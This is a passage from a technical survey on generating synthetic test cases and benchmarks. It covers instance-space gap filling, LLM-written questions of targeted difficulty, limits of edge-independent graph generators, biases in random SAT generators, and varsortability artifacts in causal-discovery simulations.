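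Generated copies of real datasets were also unreliable in a sparse part of the map. Random forests misclassified 72 percent of the cases in a small dataset of Swiss heart patients, but only about 30 percent in datasets generated for the same position. A generated dataset may therefore fill an empty area without showing how methods would perform on real data from that area.

### Targets that the search could not reach

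Muñoz's team next spread targets across the whole plane and tried to reach them with datasets the size of Iris. The search moved toward distant targets but did not reach all of them. The team could not tell whether the remaining targets were impossible to reach or only needed more computing time.

The follow-up still missed targets with ten times as many attempts, which suggests that many of the targets were impossible to reach at that dataset size. Some properties are correlated with the number of cases or classes, so a fixed size restricts the property values a dataset can have. Muñoz and Smith-Miles recommended making each new dataset the same size as the nearest real one.

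Smith-Miles and Muñoz calculate the map's boundary from the lowest and highest possible values of each property. No dataset can lie outside it, so targets there can be ruled out in advance. A target inside the boundary may still be impossible, just as no case can fill some cells of a coverage grid.

Aiming for a position on the plane is much easier than aiming for a full set of properties. In *Generating New Space-Filling Test Instances for Continuous Black-Box Optimization*, Muñoz and Smith-Miles generated functions for testing programs that search for a function's lowest point. For functions of two variables, the median error was 0.141 when they targeted eight properties and 0.004 when they targeted two coordinates. The coordinates are easier to match because many combinations of properties lead to the same point, and they kept only 51 percent of the variation in the properties.

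Researchers have since mapped many other kinds of test. MATILDA, the Melbourne group's online library, includes 10,000 time series generated to fill a map of forecasting problems. *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) mapped 6,122 driving tests, partly to find sparse areas where more tests could be added.

### BenchFill: writing questions of a chosen difficulty

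Sun and colleagues showed that a benchmark can completely miss an improvement that falls in a gap between question difficulties. Their BenchFill program tries to write a question at the middle of the gap:

1. It selects the four questions whose difficulties are closest to the target.
2. A language model writes four variants of each, guided by up to 16 nearby questions and their difficulties.
3. Other models, whose abilities the team has already estimated, attempt each variant several times. The program calculates the difficulty that best explains their successes and failures.
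4. Valid variants join the pool for the next round.

After at most eight rounds, or 128 variants, BenchFill proposes the valid variant closest to the target, and a human expert reviews it.

Sun's team added three questions to each of eight benchmarks. This cut the combined length of the three largest gaps by an average of 32.7 percent, with a range of 21 to 39 percent. Rewriting randomly chosen questions, with the same number of attempts, cut it by 17.5 percent. Placing all three questions perfectly would have cut it by only 35.1 percent, because once a large gap is split, other gaps move into the top three.

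The eight benchmarks did not include HumanEval or the five-object logic puzzles, whose largest gaps were about five times as wide as chance would produce. Gaps that wide might be harder to fill if they arise because questions in the usual format rarely have those difficulty levels.

On average, the added questions' estimated difficulties were within 0.005 of their targets, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their true difficulties may be further away, because a program that picks the closest of up to 128 noisy estimates will tend to pick a question whose estimate is close partly by luck. New attempts at the chosen questions would show how large this effect is.

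The team also released longer versions of four math tests. AMC23 grew from 40 to 80 questions, and the three AIME tests grew from 30 questions each to between 50 and 53. The added questions change the mix of difficulties, so scores on the longer versions can't be compared with scores on the originals.

*Teaching LLMs to Generate Challenging MILP Instances via Solver Feedback* (2026) used language models to fill gaps among public optimization problems by generating new problems of a requested type and size. There were few existing problems with 111 to 500 variables, and most fell into two groups.

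### MOSAIC and HARDEN: searching for failures

BenchFill and the Gaussian mixture target a chosen difficulty or location, regardless of which method does better there. MOSAIC, by Gungordu and colleagues, searches for cases on which methods perform differently, and improves the methods at the same time.

In the traveling salesman problem, each case is a map of cities, and each method is a short program that builds a route. MOSAIC takes two methods that do well on different kinds of map and searches for maps on which one method's route is much longer than the other's, then for maps where the reverse is true. A decision tree learns which kinds of map favor each method. MOSAIC stores the maps in a grid organized by their properties and records the best method for each cell. A language model uses the comparison to write new methods. In the next round, MOSAIC searches for the new methods' weaknesses.

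The maps were more varied and harder than those from earlier generators. On the new maps, five traditional methods produced routes averaging 182 percent longer than the shortest possible, compared with 148 percent on maps from the earlier generator with the best coverage. The new maps also helped MOSAIC design methods. When Gungordu's team kept the stored maps fixed instead of evolving them, the average excess route length on separate test maps rose from 9.6 to 10.2 percent.

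*HARDEN* (Kumaran, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) searches for harder versions of existing questions that keep the same correct answer. For each question, a language model writes 11 variants in each of four rounds, adding complications typical of the field. Automated checks reject a variant if it loses evidence needed for the answer, would be unrealistic in practice or no longer works in the original test. Of the rest, HARDEN keeps those that the tested model answers correctly least often, but drops any that the model never gets right.

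The team tested three sizes of the Qwen3.5 language model on questions about financial reports, medical research and contracts. Accuracy averaged 22.7 percent lower on HARDEN's questions than on questions from simpler, one-step rewriting. HARDEN lowered accuracy on 52 percent of the original questions, compared with about 13 percent for one-step rewriting.

The search can make questions look harder than they are. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 80 percent of the time, and 44 rewrites leave that chance unchanged. If the evaluator scores each rewrite on ten answers, the lowest of the 44 scores will be about 50 percent on average. HARDEN also used ten answers per variant, so unless the team collected new answers for the final scores, part of the reported drop could be chance.

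Some of the questions may also be faulty. In a small study, human reviewers accepted 39 of 40 rewrites as preserving the answer, including 19 of the 20 that HARDEN's automated check had rejected. Either the check was too strict or the reviewers missed errors. On a separate set of 21 financial questions, the check matched labels from the paper's authors 85.7 percent of the time. Kumaran's team has not measured whether questions that are hard for one model are also hard for others.

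### Estimating average performance from chosen cases

The main objection to generating test cases this way is that scores on cases chosen because the evaluated methods fail or differ on them can no longer be used to estimate average performance. In the earlier two-method example, a search for the largest difference would end at a noise level of 0 or 1, where the scores are 0.2 apart. It would not show that the scores are within 0.05 of each other over a quarter of the noise range.

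MOSAIC's results are an extreme case. On Gungordu's ordinary 50-city test maps, a simple greedy method produced routes only 22 percent longer than the shortest possible. The 182 percent on the evolved maps is an average over five methods, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but results on the evolved maps are clearly a poor guide to typical performance.

Muñoz and Smith-Miles raise the same objection to earlier work by William Langdon and Riccardo Poli, who evolved functions to maximize the difference between two search methods. Such functions exaggerate the methods' strengths and weaknesses. Muñoz and Smith-Miles found that most functions made this way fell in one part of their map, so they preferred to target locations across the whole map.

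A test set generated to fill chosen locations can still favor some methods over others. Of the 1,520 functions that Muñoz and Smith-Miles generated, 333 were unusually easy or hard for just one of three search methods, and 275 of these were hard for BFGS. BFGS follows slopes, and the generator was not designed to produce functions with useful slopes. The results identify a weakness of BFGS but do not show how often it matters in practice.

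One reply to the objection is that these cases are meant for diagnosis. A developer who wants to fix BFGS needs examples of its failures, even rare ones. This is reasonable as long as the evaluator keeps the diagnostic cases separate from those used to estimate performance, as Gungordu's team did by choosing its final methods on a separate set of maps.

Another reply is that the evaluator can reweight the results. Suppose a generated test set has 20 datasets at a noise level of 0.2 and 80 at 0.8, and method A's unweighted average is 0.63 to B's 0.70. Reweighting to match the earlier user, who has 90% of datasets at 0.2, raises A's average to 0.80 and puts it ahead. However, the reweighted estimate is less precise. If scores vary equally at both noise levels, these 100 datasets give an estimate only about as precise as 25 drawn from the user's own mix. Sun and colleagues describe a similar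 correction that moves a benchmark's distribution of difficulty closer to a chosen target.

Reweighting requires a known target distribution and at least some cases in every region that matters. It also assumes that the cases in each region are typical of it, which is doubtful when a search has selected them by score. If HARDEN finds the hardest of 44 versions of a contract question, giving contract questions the right total weight does not correct for that selection. The evaluator would also need to know how often contracts that difficult occur in practice, which the search does not estimate.

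## What a generator cannot produce

A search for missing test cases can find only datasets that its generator can make. Some limits come from the parameter ranges, and the evaluator can remove them by widening the ranges. Others come from how the program builds a dataset, and no setting removes those. The best-understood example is the number of triangles in a random graph.

### Independent edges and missing triangles

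Many graph generators, including the Erdős–Rényi graph and GraphWorld's block model, assign each pair of nodes an edge probability and then draw each edge independently. *On the Power of Edge Independent Graph Models* (Chanpuriya et al., 2021) proves that such a generator cannot produce graphs with many triangles unless those graphs closely resemble one another.

They measure the resemblance by the overlap, which is the average number of edges that two of the generator's graphs share, divided by the average number of edges in one graph. An overlap of 1 means that the generator makes the same graph every time. If V is the expected number of edges, then

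expected triangles ≤ (√2/3) × (overlap × V)^(3/2).

With 10,000 expected edges and an overlap of 0.01, two graphs share 100 edges on average, and the ceiling is 0.471 × 100^(3/2), or about 471 triangles.

Real networks can have far more triangles than a generator with independent edges and low overlap can produce. One network in SNAP, a Stanford collection of network datasets, links physicists who coauthored papers on general relativity. It has 14,496 edges and 48,260 triangles. With the same number of edges and an overlap of 1 percent, a generator with independent edges could average at most 823 triangles. A single paper with 20 authors can create 1,140, because it links all 20 to one another. To average 48,260, the generator would need an overlap of at least 15 percent. An Erdős–Rényi generator with the same number of nodes and edges has an overlap of about 0.1 percent and averages 28 triangles.

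The proof compares two sums. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability of an edge between nodes i and j. Two separate graphs both contain that edge with probability Pᵢⱼ², so adding up Pᵢⱼ² over all pairs gives the expected number of shared edges, which is overlap × V. Three nodes form a triangle with probability PᵢⱼPⱼₖPᵢₖ, because the edges are independent. If λ₁, …, λₙ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of probabilities, then

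λ₁² + … + λₙ² = 2 × overlap × V,

λ₁³ + … + λₙ³ = 6 × expected triangles.

The 2 and the 6 appear because the matrix counts each pair twice and each triangle six times. No eigenvalue is larger than the square root of the sum of squares, so the sum of cubes is at most the sum of squares raised to the power 3/2. Dividing by 6 gives the theorem.

Triangles are common only if individual edges are likely, and likely edges reappear from one graph to the next. The overlap cannot exceed the highest edge probability, so if no pair of nodes has more than a 1 percent chance of an edge, the overlap is at most 0.01.

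The theorem also applies to neural networks that learn edge probabilities from a real graph. Chanpuriya's team cite tests of several such models on a citation network with 2,802 triangles. No model averaged more than 1,461 triangles, and the counts rose with the overlap. Better training could not have fixed this shortfall without making the graphs more alike.

### What the theorem does not cover

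The theorem applies to each fixed set of edge probabilities. An evaluator who draws new parameters for every dataset samples from a mixture of many such sets, and a mixture can exceed the theorem's ceiling.

The 9-node random graphs from earlier are an example. When the evaluator draws p evenly between 0 and 1 for each graph, every edge has a 1/2 chance of appearing, the expected number of edges is 18 and the overlap is 1/2. The theorem's upper limit for those values is an average of 12.7 triangles, but these graphs average 21 because their edges are not independent. If a given edge is present, the graph probably has a high p and therefore many other edges.

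A mixture of settings still can't average more triangles than the setting with the highest average. Suppose every setting produces about 14,496 edges and gives no pair of nodes more than a 1 percent chance of being connected. Each setting, and therefore any mixture of them, can then average at most 823 triangles, even with a million parameter combinations drawn from that range. The theorem limits only the average, so an occasional graph could have more, but fewer than 2 percent of the graphs could match the physicists' 48,260.

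Overlap is also an imperfect measure of variety because it depends on how the nodes are labeled. A program that copied the physicists' network and shuffled the labels each time would have an overlap of about 0.1 percent, even though every graph would have the same structure. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the shuffled edges are not independent. For generators with dependent edges, Chanpuriya and colleagues suggest matching the nodes of two graphs as closely as possible before counting shared edges.

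### Letting edges depend on one another

In *On the Role of Edge Dependency in Graph Generative Models*, the same team (Chanpuriya, Sotiropoulos and colleagues, 2023) works out how far dependence between edges relaxes the limit. They distinguish three kinds of generator: those with independent edges, those that draw random traits for each node separately and then link nodes according to their traits, and those whose edges can depend on one another in any way. For a given number of nodes, the limit on triangles is proportional to the overlap cubed for independent edges, to the overlap to the power 3/2 for node traits, and to the overlap itself for arbitrary dependence.

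The table applies their examples to graphs with 1,000 nodes. All three generators average 4,995 edges and have an overlap of 0.01.

| Edges | Example | Average triangles |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Link each pair with probability 1% | 166 |
| Dependent through node traits | Make each node active with probability 10%, then link all active nodes | 166,167 |
| Dependent in any way | Link every pair with probability 1%, otherwise none | 1,661,670 |

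The last generator would be useless for testing, because 99 of every 100 graphs would have no edges. Dependence between edges makes high triangle counts possible but does not make the graphs realistic. GraphVAE, a neural generator, allows edges to depend on one another in any way, but when it was trained on a single real network with the overlap kept low, its graphs were very different from the original. Simpler generators that copied randomly chosen groups of nodes that were all linked to one another preserved more triangles but did not reproduce how well connected the network was as a whole.

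Bu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Edge Probability Graph Models Beyond Edge Independency*, make edges dependent without changing any edge's probability. Their method, binding, puts pairs of nodes into groups and draws one random number between 0 and 1 for each group. It then adds every edge in the group whose probability is at least that number. If three edges that would form a triangle each have a probability of 10 percent, binding them raises the chance that all three appear from 0.1 percent, when they are drawn independently, to 10 percent. The overlap and the expected degrees stay the same.

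Bu's team tested binding on a Facebook network, using edge probabilities based only on how many friends each person has. Independent edges produced 12 percent of the real number of triangles, while two versions of binding produced 101 and 103 percent, as expected, because the team had fitted the program to the triangle count. They did not fit the share of connected triples that close into triangles, which was 0.52 in the real network but only 0.26 and 0.34 with binding. When they later fitted connected triples as well and adjusted the edge probabilities, the share rose to 0.52.

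Binding also has practical drawbacks. Generating a graph the size of the Facebook network took 0.1 seconds with independent edges, 1.7 seconds with the faster version of binding and 49 seconds with the slower one. Binding leaves more nodes with no edges. Calculating the expected number of triangles takes time proportional to the cube of the number of nodes, unless many nodes are interchangeable.

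Random geometric graphs, which link nearby points, also get around the limit, with an overlap of only about 1 percent, but users can't tune their clustering because it depends entirely on the number of dimensions. BTER blends several models into one fixed set of edge probabilities, so the theorem still applies. It produced 88 percent of the Facebook network's triangles, but its graphs had an overlap of 68 percent, compared with about 6 percent for binding.

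### Watts–Strogatz and other small worlds

A generator may also reach only part of the class of datasets it is supposed to represent. A sparse network is called a small world if most nodes are a few steps apart and a node's neighbors are often linked to each other. Many researchers generate small worlds with the Watts–Strogatz model, which starts with a ring of nodes and creates shortcuts across it by moving one end of some edges. The model picks new endpoints with equal probability, so no node becomes a hub, whatever share of the edges is moved. Many real small worlds have hubs, or tight communities with few links between them.

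In *Small world is not enough*, Thiriot (2020) tested whether this matters by simulating epidemics, changes of opinion and the spread of culture on small-world networks from five generators. On Watts–Strogatz networks, epidemics usually infected either about 1 percent of people or more than 95 percent, with some intermediate outcomes on small networks. Across all five generators, the same disease infected anywhere from 0 to 99 percent. A researcher who used only Watts–Strogatz would have been too confident about the possible outcomes.

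Thiriot then compared networks with similar size, density, clustering and average path length. Where clustering was around 0.2, epidemics were about half as large on networks with a dense core and a sparse periphery as on the others. Where clustering was around 0.02, epidemics were similar on networks from all the generators. An omitted property therefore matters in some parts of the parameter space and not in others.

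The matching was only approximate, which weakens this evidence. In the group with 1,000 nodes and a clustering of 0.22, the density was 0.016 ± 0.017. People in some of these networks may have had more contacts, which alone would change how far a disease spreads. Closer matching on density would show how much of the difference comes from properties outside Thiriot's list.

### Random and industrial logic problems

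There is a longer record of generated and real logic problems favoring different methods. In the Boolean satisfiability problem, or SAT, a program must decide whether some choice of true and false for a formula's variables makes the formula true. The formula is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₅", and each clause needs at least one true part. The standard random generator, random 3-SAT, picks three variables for each clause and negates each with probability 1/2. Industrial formulas come from tasks such as checking the design of a computer chip.

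In industrial SAT formulas, variables tend to form communities, sharing many clauses with variables in the same community and few with variables outside it. *Community Structure in Industrial SAT Instances* (2016) reports that most industrial formulas also have a scale-free structure, in which a few variables appear extremely often. Random 3-SAT almost never produces either pattern because it chooses variables uniformly and independently for each clause.

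Different solvers suit industrial and random formulas. Conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL) guesses values until it reaches a contradiction, then adds a clause that rules out the cause. Look-ahead solvers try out several variables before each guess and choose the one that simplifies the formula most. *On the Expressive Power of GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability* (Peltonen and Wattenhofer, 2026) describes CDCL as effective on industrial formulas with strong communities and look-ahead as better suited to random ones. An evaluator who varied only the numbers of variables and clauses in random 3-SAT could therefore recommend the wrong solver to a chip designer.

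Mull, Fremont and Seshia (2016) showed in *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* that adding communities to the generator, as a program called community attachment does, isn't enough to solve this problem. When CDCL finds that a formula has no solution, its steps amount to a proof in a simple logical system called resolution, so it can't finish faster than the shortest such proof. They proved that community-attachment formulas with relatively few but strong communities almost always need exponentially long resolution proofs. Since CDCL solves many large industrial formulas quickly, those formulas probably have some other helpful structure that the generator leaves out.

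Researchers still use community attachment. *GraphBench* (2025) includes it among its SAT generators and excludes parameter ranges in which the solver Kissat solved no formula in between 1 and 5,000 seconds. This keeps the test practical, but it could remove formulas that Kissat cannot solve but a different kind of solver could solve easily.

A newer generator copies other properties from a chosen benchmark. *Target-Aware Data Augmentation for SAT Prediction* (2026) describes a program that first fixes a solution, then builds clauses around it. The number of parts that the solution makes true in each clause follows the benchmark's distribution. The program also matches how often variables appear. But it builds the clauses independently, so nothing in this procedure would recreate the benchmark's communities.

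Peltonen and Wattenhofer found a gap that affects graph neural networks trained to solve SAT. A message-passing network can't tell two nodes apart if their surroundings look the same at every distance. For example, a formula whose clauses require x₁ = x₃, x₁ ≠ x₂ and x₂ ≠ x₃ has a solution, but changing the last condition to x₂ = x₃ leaves it with none. Each variable and each negation appears in exactly two clauses in both versions, so the network gives the same answer for both.

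Such regularity is rare in random formulas, where the network can usually distinguish the nodes after a few rounds of messages. Formulas from the International SAT Competition often needed more rounds, and for some, no number of rounds was enough to predict a solution. Researchers often train these networks on random formulas because they are easy to generate, so they could miss this weakness. Some now test the two kinds separately. *Learning to Rank the Initial Branching Order of SAT Solvers* (2026), for example, reports experiments on random formulas, a mixed collection and industrial formulas.

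Random 3-SAT can produce any formula with three variables per clause. But with 200 variables and 1,000 clauses, there are about 10^7,021 possible lists of clauses, so rare structures practically never appear. *Hard Instances on Demand* (Fravel, Koutecký and Tsitsei, 2026) measured what random draws miss in terms of solving time. An optimizer that chose the clauses directly found a formula 26 times as hard for a group of three solvers as the hardest one from an equal budget of random draws. That formula was also harder than 78 percent of the 498 SAT Competition formulas of similar size.

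The optimizer's only objective was to slow the solvers down, so its formulas need not resemble industrial ones in any other way. The harder competition formulas all came from families that experts built using their knowledge of what makes SAT difficult.

### Properties nobody measured

A coverage score describes only the properties that someone chose to measure. Suppose an evaluator divides average degree and homogeneity into ten bins each and generates graphs in all 100 cells, so coverage is 100 percent. If the evaluator then adds triangle count, also with ten bins, and every graph falls in the lowest one, coverage drops to 10 percent even though the graphs are the same. Measuring more properties helps, but the list is never complete, as the nine-node graphs showed.

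The evaluator needs to find the omissions that affect the methods under test; the others are harmless. One way is to design the generator without using certain properties, then compare those properties in the generated and real data. These held-back properties are more informative than the fitted ones. In the Facebook test, binding matched the triangle count it was fitted to, but not the share of connected triples that were closed.

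Thiriot recommends using several generators that agree on the listed properties. If they match closely but a method's scores still differ between them, some unlisted property must matter. Similar scores are weaker evidence that no unlisted property matters, because the generators may share a flaw. Erdős–Rényi graphs and block models both draw edges independently, so both could miss the same effect of triangles. Thiriot also found that geometric graphs gave results very close to those from Watts–Strogatz, so adding them revealed little. The generators should work as differently as possible.

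The evaluator can also start with a real dataset and randomize everything except the listed properties. In the physicists' network, a program could repeatedly pick two edges, A–B and C–D, and replace them with A–D and C–B. Everyone keeps the same number of co-authors, but most of the triangles disappear. If a method's score changes by more than chance would explain, the method responds to something besides how many co-authors each person has. The evaluator can repeat the test while also preserving triangles, then communities, until the score stops changing. The resulting list of properties is specific to that method and dataset.

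## Causal inference: when the generator's settings give away the answer

A generator can add unintended patterns to data as well as leave out properties of real data. In 2021, researchers found that one such pattern could explain much of the success of several leading methods for causal discovery, the task of working out from data which variables cause which. Researchers have since found a second pattern, proposed new generators and debated how much to rely on generated data.

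### Outcomes that nobody observes

Research on causes relies on generated data because the correct answers are rarely known. Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that no real dataset contains the outcomes of actions that people didn't take. If a vaccinated person stays healthy, for example, nobody can observe what would have happened without the vaccine. Randomized trials measure average effects, but they are expensive and sometimes unethical. Researchers can try to estimate the missing outcomes, but according to *Do Contemporary Causal Inference Models Capture Real-World Heterogeneity?* (2024), methods for checking such estimates have the same difficulties as the methods that produce them.

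In causal discovery, the correct answer is a graph with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Experts know this graph for very few real systems. One popular test case uses measurements of 11 proteins in cells, and even its 17-arrow graph comes from expert consensus.

Most generators for this field use a structural causal model, a set of equations that compute each variable from its direct causes and a random noise term. A model with two variables might be

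A = N₁

B = 1.5A + N₂,

where N₁ and N₂ are independent noise. The researcher wrote the equations, so the true graph is known: one arrow from A to B. The model also supplies the unobservable outcomes. Suppose A is 1 and N₂ is 0.5, which makes B equal to 2. To find what B would have been if A had been 2, the program changes A, keeps the same noise and gets 3.5. Ferdous and Gani (2026), in *Composable Causality*, do this for time series. Their toolkit, DTCD, saves every random draw and reuses it after an intervention.

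### Sorting by variance

If both noise terms have a variance of 1, A has a variance of 1 and B has a variance of 1.5² + 1 = 3.25. When the noise is normally distributed, the same data also fit a model in which B causes A, with A = 0.46B plus noise of variance 0.31. The correlation between A and B therefore doesn't show which one is the cause. But someone who knows that effects usually vary more than causes in this generator can guess that A is the cause because it has the smaller variance.

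The guess depends on the units. If A is a length in meters, recording it in centimeters multiplies its variance by 10,000, and the same rule then gives B as the cause.

Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, measured how well sorting variables by variance recovers the causal order in the data researchers usually generate. They defined varsortability as the share of directed paths in the causal graph that lead from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means sorting by variance recovers the causal order perfectly, and 0.5 means variance carries no information about it.

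In common simulations, varsortability averaged above 0.94. Researchers often draw the strength of each arrow uniformly between 0.5 and 2, with a random sign. Two thirds of these strengths are above 1, so the effect varies more than the cause unless other paths between the two variables cancel some of the variation. Weaker arrows often have the same result because the effect also has its own noise. These differences in variation build up along chains of causes.

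Reisach's team wrote a baseline called sortnregress to show what a method could achieve with this pattern alone. It sorts the variables by variance, then uses regression to predict each one from those before it, dropping weak predictors. On graphs with 50 variables, it matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, two leading methods that search for a graph by continuous optimization.

The team then standardized the data by rescaling every variable to a variance of 1. This leaves the true graph unchanged but lowers varsortability to exactly 0.5. NOTEARS performed far worse, as did the version of GOLEM that assumes equal noise variances. The version that allows unequal variances improved, so the original scale of the data had been hurting its performance.

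NOTEARS is sensitive to scale because it minimizes the total squared prediction error. In the two-variable example, an arrow from A to B leaves an error of 1 + 1 = 2, while an arrow from B to A leaves 3.25 + 0.31 = 3.56. NOTEARS would therefore select the correct arrow, but a change of units can reverse the result. Reisach and colleagues conjecture that in larger graphs, the first few steps of the optimization largely determine the directions of the arrows.

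The problem persisted with nonlinear equations. On one nonlinear dataset, the team drew an arrow from every variable to every other variable with higher variance. The resulting graphs implied an average of 7.7 wrong intervention effects, compared with 27.9 when the variables were ordered at random. Similarly, in an earlier competition on climate data, ordinary regression on raw data beat causal discovery algorithms because the size of the coefficients revealed the causal links.

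Real measurements have arbitrary units, so a method can't justify using variance by assuming that causes vary less than their effects. On the protein data, varsortability was only 0.57, and the methods that did best on generated data had no consistent advantage.

Benchmark designers can still reproduce the problem by accident. After questions from reviewers, Ferdous and Gani checked their own time-series benchmark, released in November 2026, and found an average varsortability of 0.93. They scored methods by F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of reported arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows found.

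| Method | Raw data | Standardized data |
|---|---|---|
| DYNOTEARS (NOTEARS for time series) | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Sorting by variance | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Random order | 0.79 | 0.79 |

A random order does well here because many arrows run from an earlier time to a later one, so their direction is obvious. The sorting baseline can improve on a random order only for arrows between variables at the same time, and it achieved most of that possible improvement. It also scored higher on larger graphs, with an F1 of 0.70 for 4 variables and 0.94 for 32. Using larger graphs without standardizing the data would have made the benchmark easier for a method that does no causal reasoning.

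### A pattern that survives standardizing

After the 2021 finding, many researchers began to standardize their generated data. Reisach, Tami and colleagues (2023), in *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order*, showed that standardizing leaves a second pattern. A variable's R², the share of its variance that a linear regression on all the other variables can explain, tends to rise from causes to effects, and rescaling does not change it.

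Extending the earlier example to a chain of five variables shows where the pattern comes from. Each variable is 1.5 times the previous one plus noise with a variance of 1.

| Variable | Raw variance | Standardized variance | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1 | 0.692 |
| B | 3.25 | 1 | 0.905 |
| C | 8.31 | 1 | 0.963 |
| D | 19.70 | 1 | 0.984 |
| E | 45.33 | 1 | 0.978 |

The noise added at each step stays the same size while the total variance grows, so noise makes up all of A's variance but only 2 percent of E's. Later variables are therefore almost completely predictable. Sorting by R² puts nine of the ten pairs in the right order, an R²-sortability of 0.9. Only D and E are reversed, because D has an effect that helps predict it and E has none. With just A and B, both would have an R² of 0.692, so sorting by R² would not order them.

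Reisach and colleagues proved that R² approaches 1 as a chain gets longer if the average logarithm of the arrows' absolute strengths is above zero and the noise variances stay within fixed limits. The usual range, with strengths spread evenly between 0.5 and 2, meets the condition on the average, which is about 0.15. Weaker arrows reduce this rise in R², but they also make distant effects fade until no method can detect them.

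The team tested a baseline that sorts variables by R² on standardized data from 1,000 generated models with 20 variables each. They compared it with PC and FGES, two established methods that don't depend on scale. PC and FGES often link two variables without giving a direction, and the team filled in the correct one, which favored those methods. In Erdős–Rényi graphs with R²-sortability near 1, the baseline still beat PC and at least matched FGES. In graphs with hubs, it beat both except at the lowest levels of R²-sortability.

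This pattern is harder to dismiss as unrealistic, because it doesn't depend on units. R²-sortability on the protein data was 0.82, so a method that uses R² could have an advantage on some real data. But the advantage was small here. The R² baseline's graphs gave an average of 48.1 wrong intervention effects, compared with 43.7 for PC, 52.6 for a random order and 53 for a graph with no arrows. One dataset with 11 variables can't show how common the pattern is.

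### Attempts at a neutral generator

Several teams have tried to remove both patterns from the generator. The internally standardized structural causal model, or iSCM, rescales each variable to a variance of 1 before using it to compute the next. In the five-variable chain, every neighboring pair would then have the same correlation, 0.83, and the chain would look the same from either end.

Herman, Wahl and colleagues (2025), in *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation*, compared iSCM with other repairs and found that the repairs often overcorrect. iSCM removes varsortability and nearly removes R²-sortability in sparse graphs, but in denser graphs R² tends to fall from causes to effects. Another repair makes the causes explain exactly half of each variable's variance. The resulting R² pattern is as strong as the one from the usual generators but runs in the opposite direction,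 so a method could do just as well by reversing its sort order.

Herman's team propose a new way to sample arrow strengths and noise levels, with three requirements. The model must not depend on the units of measurement, it must allow causes and noise to be arbitrarily strong or weak relative to each other, and the numbers in one variable's equation must not depend on distant parts of the graph.

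They argue that any data from a structural causal model should have a mild tendency for R² to fall from causes to effects, so they do not try to bring R²-sortability to 0.5. If they are right, a generator with no R² pattern would be slightly unrealistic. Real measurements don't yet settle the question, because Lohse and Wahl found opposite extremes of sortability in two time series, one from rivers and one from a laboratory device with known causes.

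### Rankings of treatment-effect estimators

Generator settings also affect comparisons of methods that estimate the conditional average treatment effect (CATE), which is the average effect of a treatment among people with the same measured characteristics. In *Doing Great at Estimating CATE?*, Curth and van der Schaar (2021) examined two popular benchmarks, IHDP and ACIC2016, which combine characteristics of real people with simulated outcomes. They concluded that both benchmarks inherently favor some algorithms and that researchers rarely acknowledge this.

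As an invented example, suppose x is a patient's age on some scale and the outcome without treatment is the complicated curve eˣ. If the outcome with treatment is eˣ + 2x, the effect is 2x, and a method that models the effect directly only has to fit a straight line. If the outcome with treatment is 2x, the effect is 2x − eˣ, which is as complicated as the untreated outcome, but a method that fits the two outcomes separately can benefit from the simple treated outcome. Although the patients are identical in both versions, a benchmark that uses only one version will tend to favor one kind of method.

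Curth, van der Schaar and two co-authors made this kind of change to IHDP later in 2021. According to Poinsot and colleagues, they made the treatment effect linear without changing the patients' characteristics, and the ranking of methods shifted significantly.

A generator can also leave out the main difficulty, which is separating a treatment's effect from the reasons people receive it. DTCD provides the exact effect for each individual, and on its data an estimator called TARNet had the lowest error of the four tested, with both linear and nonlinear equations. But Ferdous and Gani assigned treatment by the equivalent of a coin flip. In ordinary medical records, sicker patients may be more likely to receive a treatment, so an estimator must separate the treatment's effect from the effect of being sicker. The DTCD ranking gives no evidence about which estimator does that best.

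### CausalProfiler and its coverage guarantee

Because one set of equations can favor a method, an evaluator can test methods on many sets. *CausalProfiler* (Panayiotou, Poinsot and colleagues, 2025; revised 2026) presents a generator for this purpose. The user first defines a space of interest, which specifies a class of causal models, the causal questions to ask and the amount of data. For example, the space might contain models with 10 to 15 yes-or-no variables and questions about what would have happened to particular individuals. The generator then samples a graph, equations, data and questions from this space, and uses the equations to estimate the correct answers.

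For variables with a few possible values, each equation is a set of lookup tables. The program divides the range of the noise into regions and gives each region a table that maps the values of the causes to a value of the effect. In a drug model, one region might contain patients who recover only with treatment, and another patients who never recover.

Panayiotou's team proved that, for discrete models with the maximum number of noise regions, every causal dataset in the chosen space has a positive probability of appearing. This rules out gaps that more sampling could never fill, such as the 33 of 37 possible edge counts that the Barabási–Albert generator cannot produce in nine-node graphs. But the proof does not establish how large the probability is. For example, an Erdős–Rényi graph with nine nodes and p = 1/2 could have no edges, but this is extremely unlikely.

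The same thing happens with lookup tables. Suppose a variable with ten possible values has a single cause, also with ten. There are 10¹⁰ possible tables from cause to effect, but only 10! = 3,628,800 are one-to-one, meaning that each value of the cause has a different effect. If the program picks tables uniformly, about one in 2,756 is one-to-one, and a sample of 500 has only a 17 percent chance of including one. Many causal methods assume one-to-one relationships, so an evaluator could easily test them without a single discrete case that fits the assumption.

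Panayiotou and colleagues say that the guarantee does not ensure even coverage. They recommend measuring the properties of the generated models to find which kinds are rare. Linear models, for instance, are unlikely to appear unless the user asks for them.

In the main experiment, four methods estimated average treatment effects in four spaces. The team drew 500 models from each space and asked five questions about each model. The table gives the mean squared errors.

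| Space | DCM | NCM | VACA | CausalNF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 15–20 variables | 0.153 | 0.462 | 0.421 | 0.463 |
| Neural network, 15–20 variables | 0.028 | 0.011 | 0.009 | 0.016 |
| Neural network, 20–25 variables | 0.027 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.016 |
| Same, with 50 samples instead of 1,000 | 0.078 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.036 |

DCM had the lowest average error when the equations were linear and the highest when they were small neural networks. Despite its low average in the linear cases, a few of its errors there were very large, the largest being 34. VACA failed to produce an answer in 53 percent of the linear cases, so its linear average probably covers only the remaining cases.

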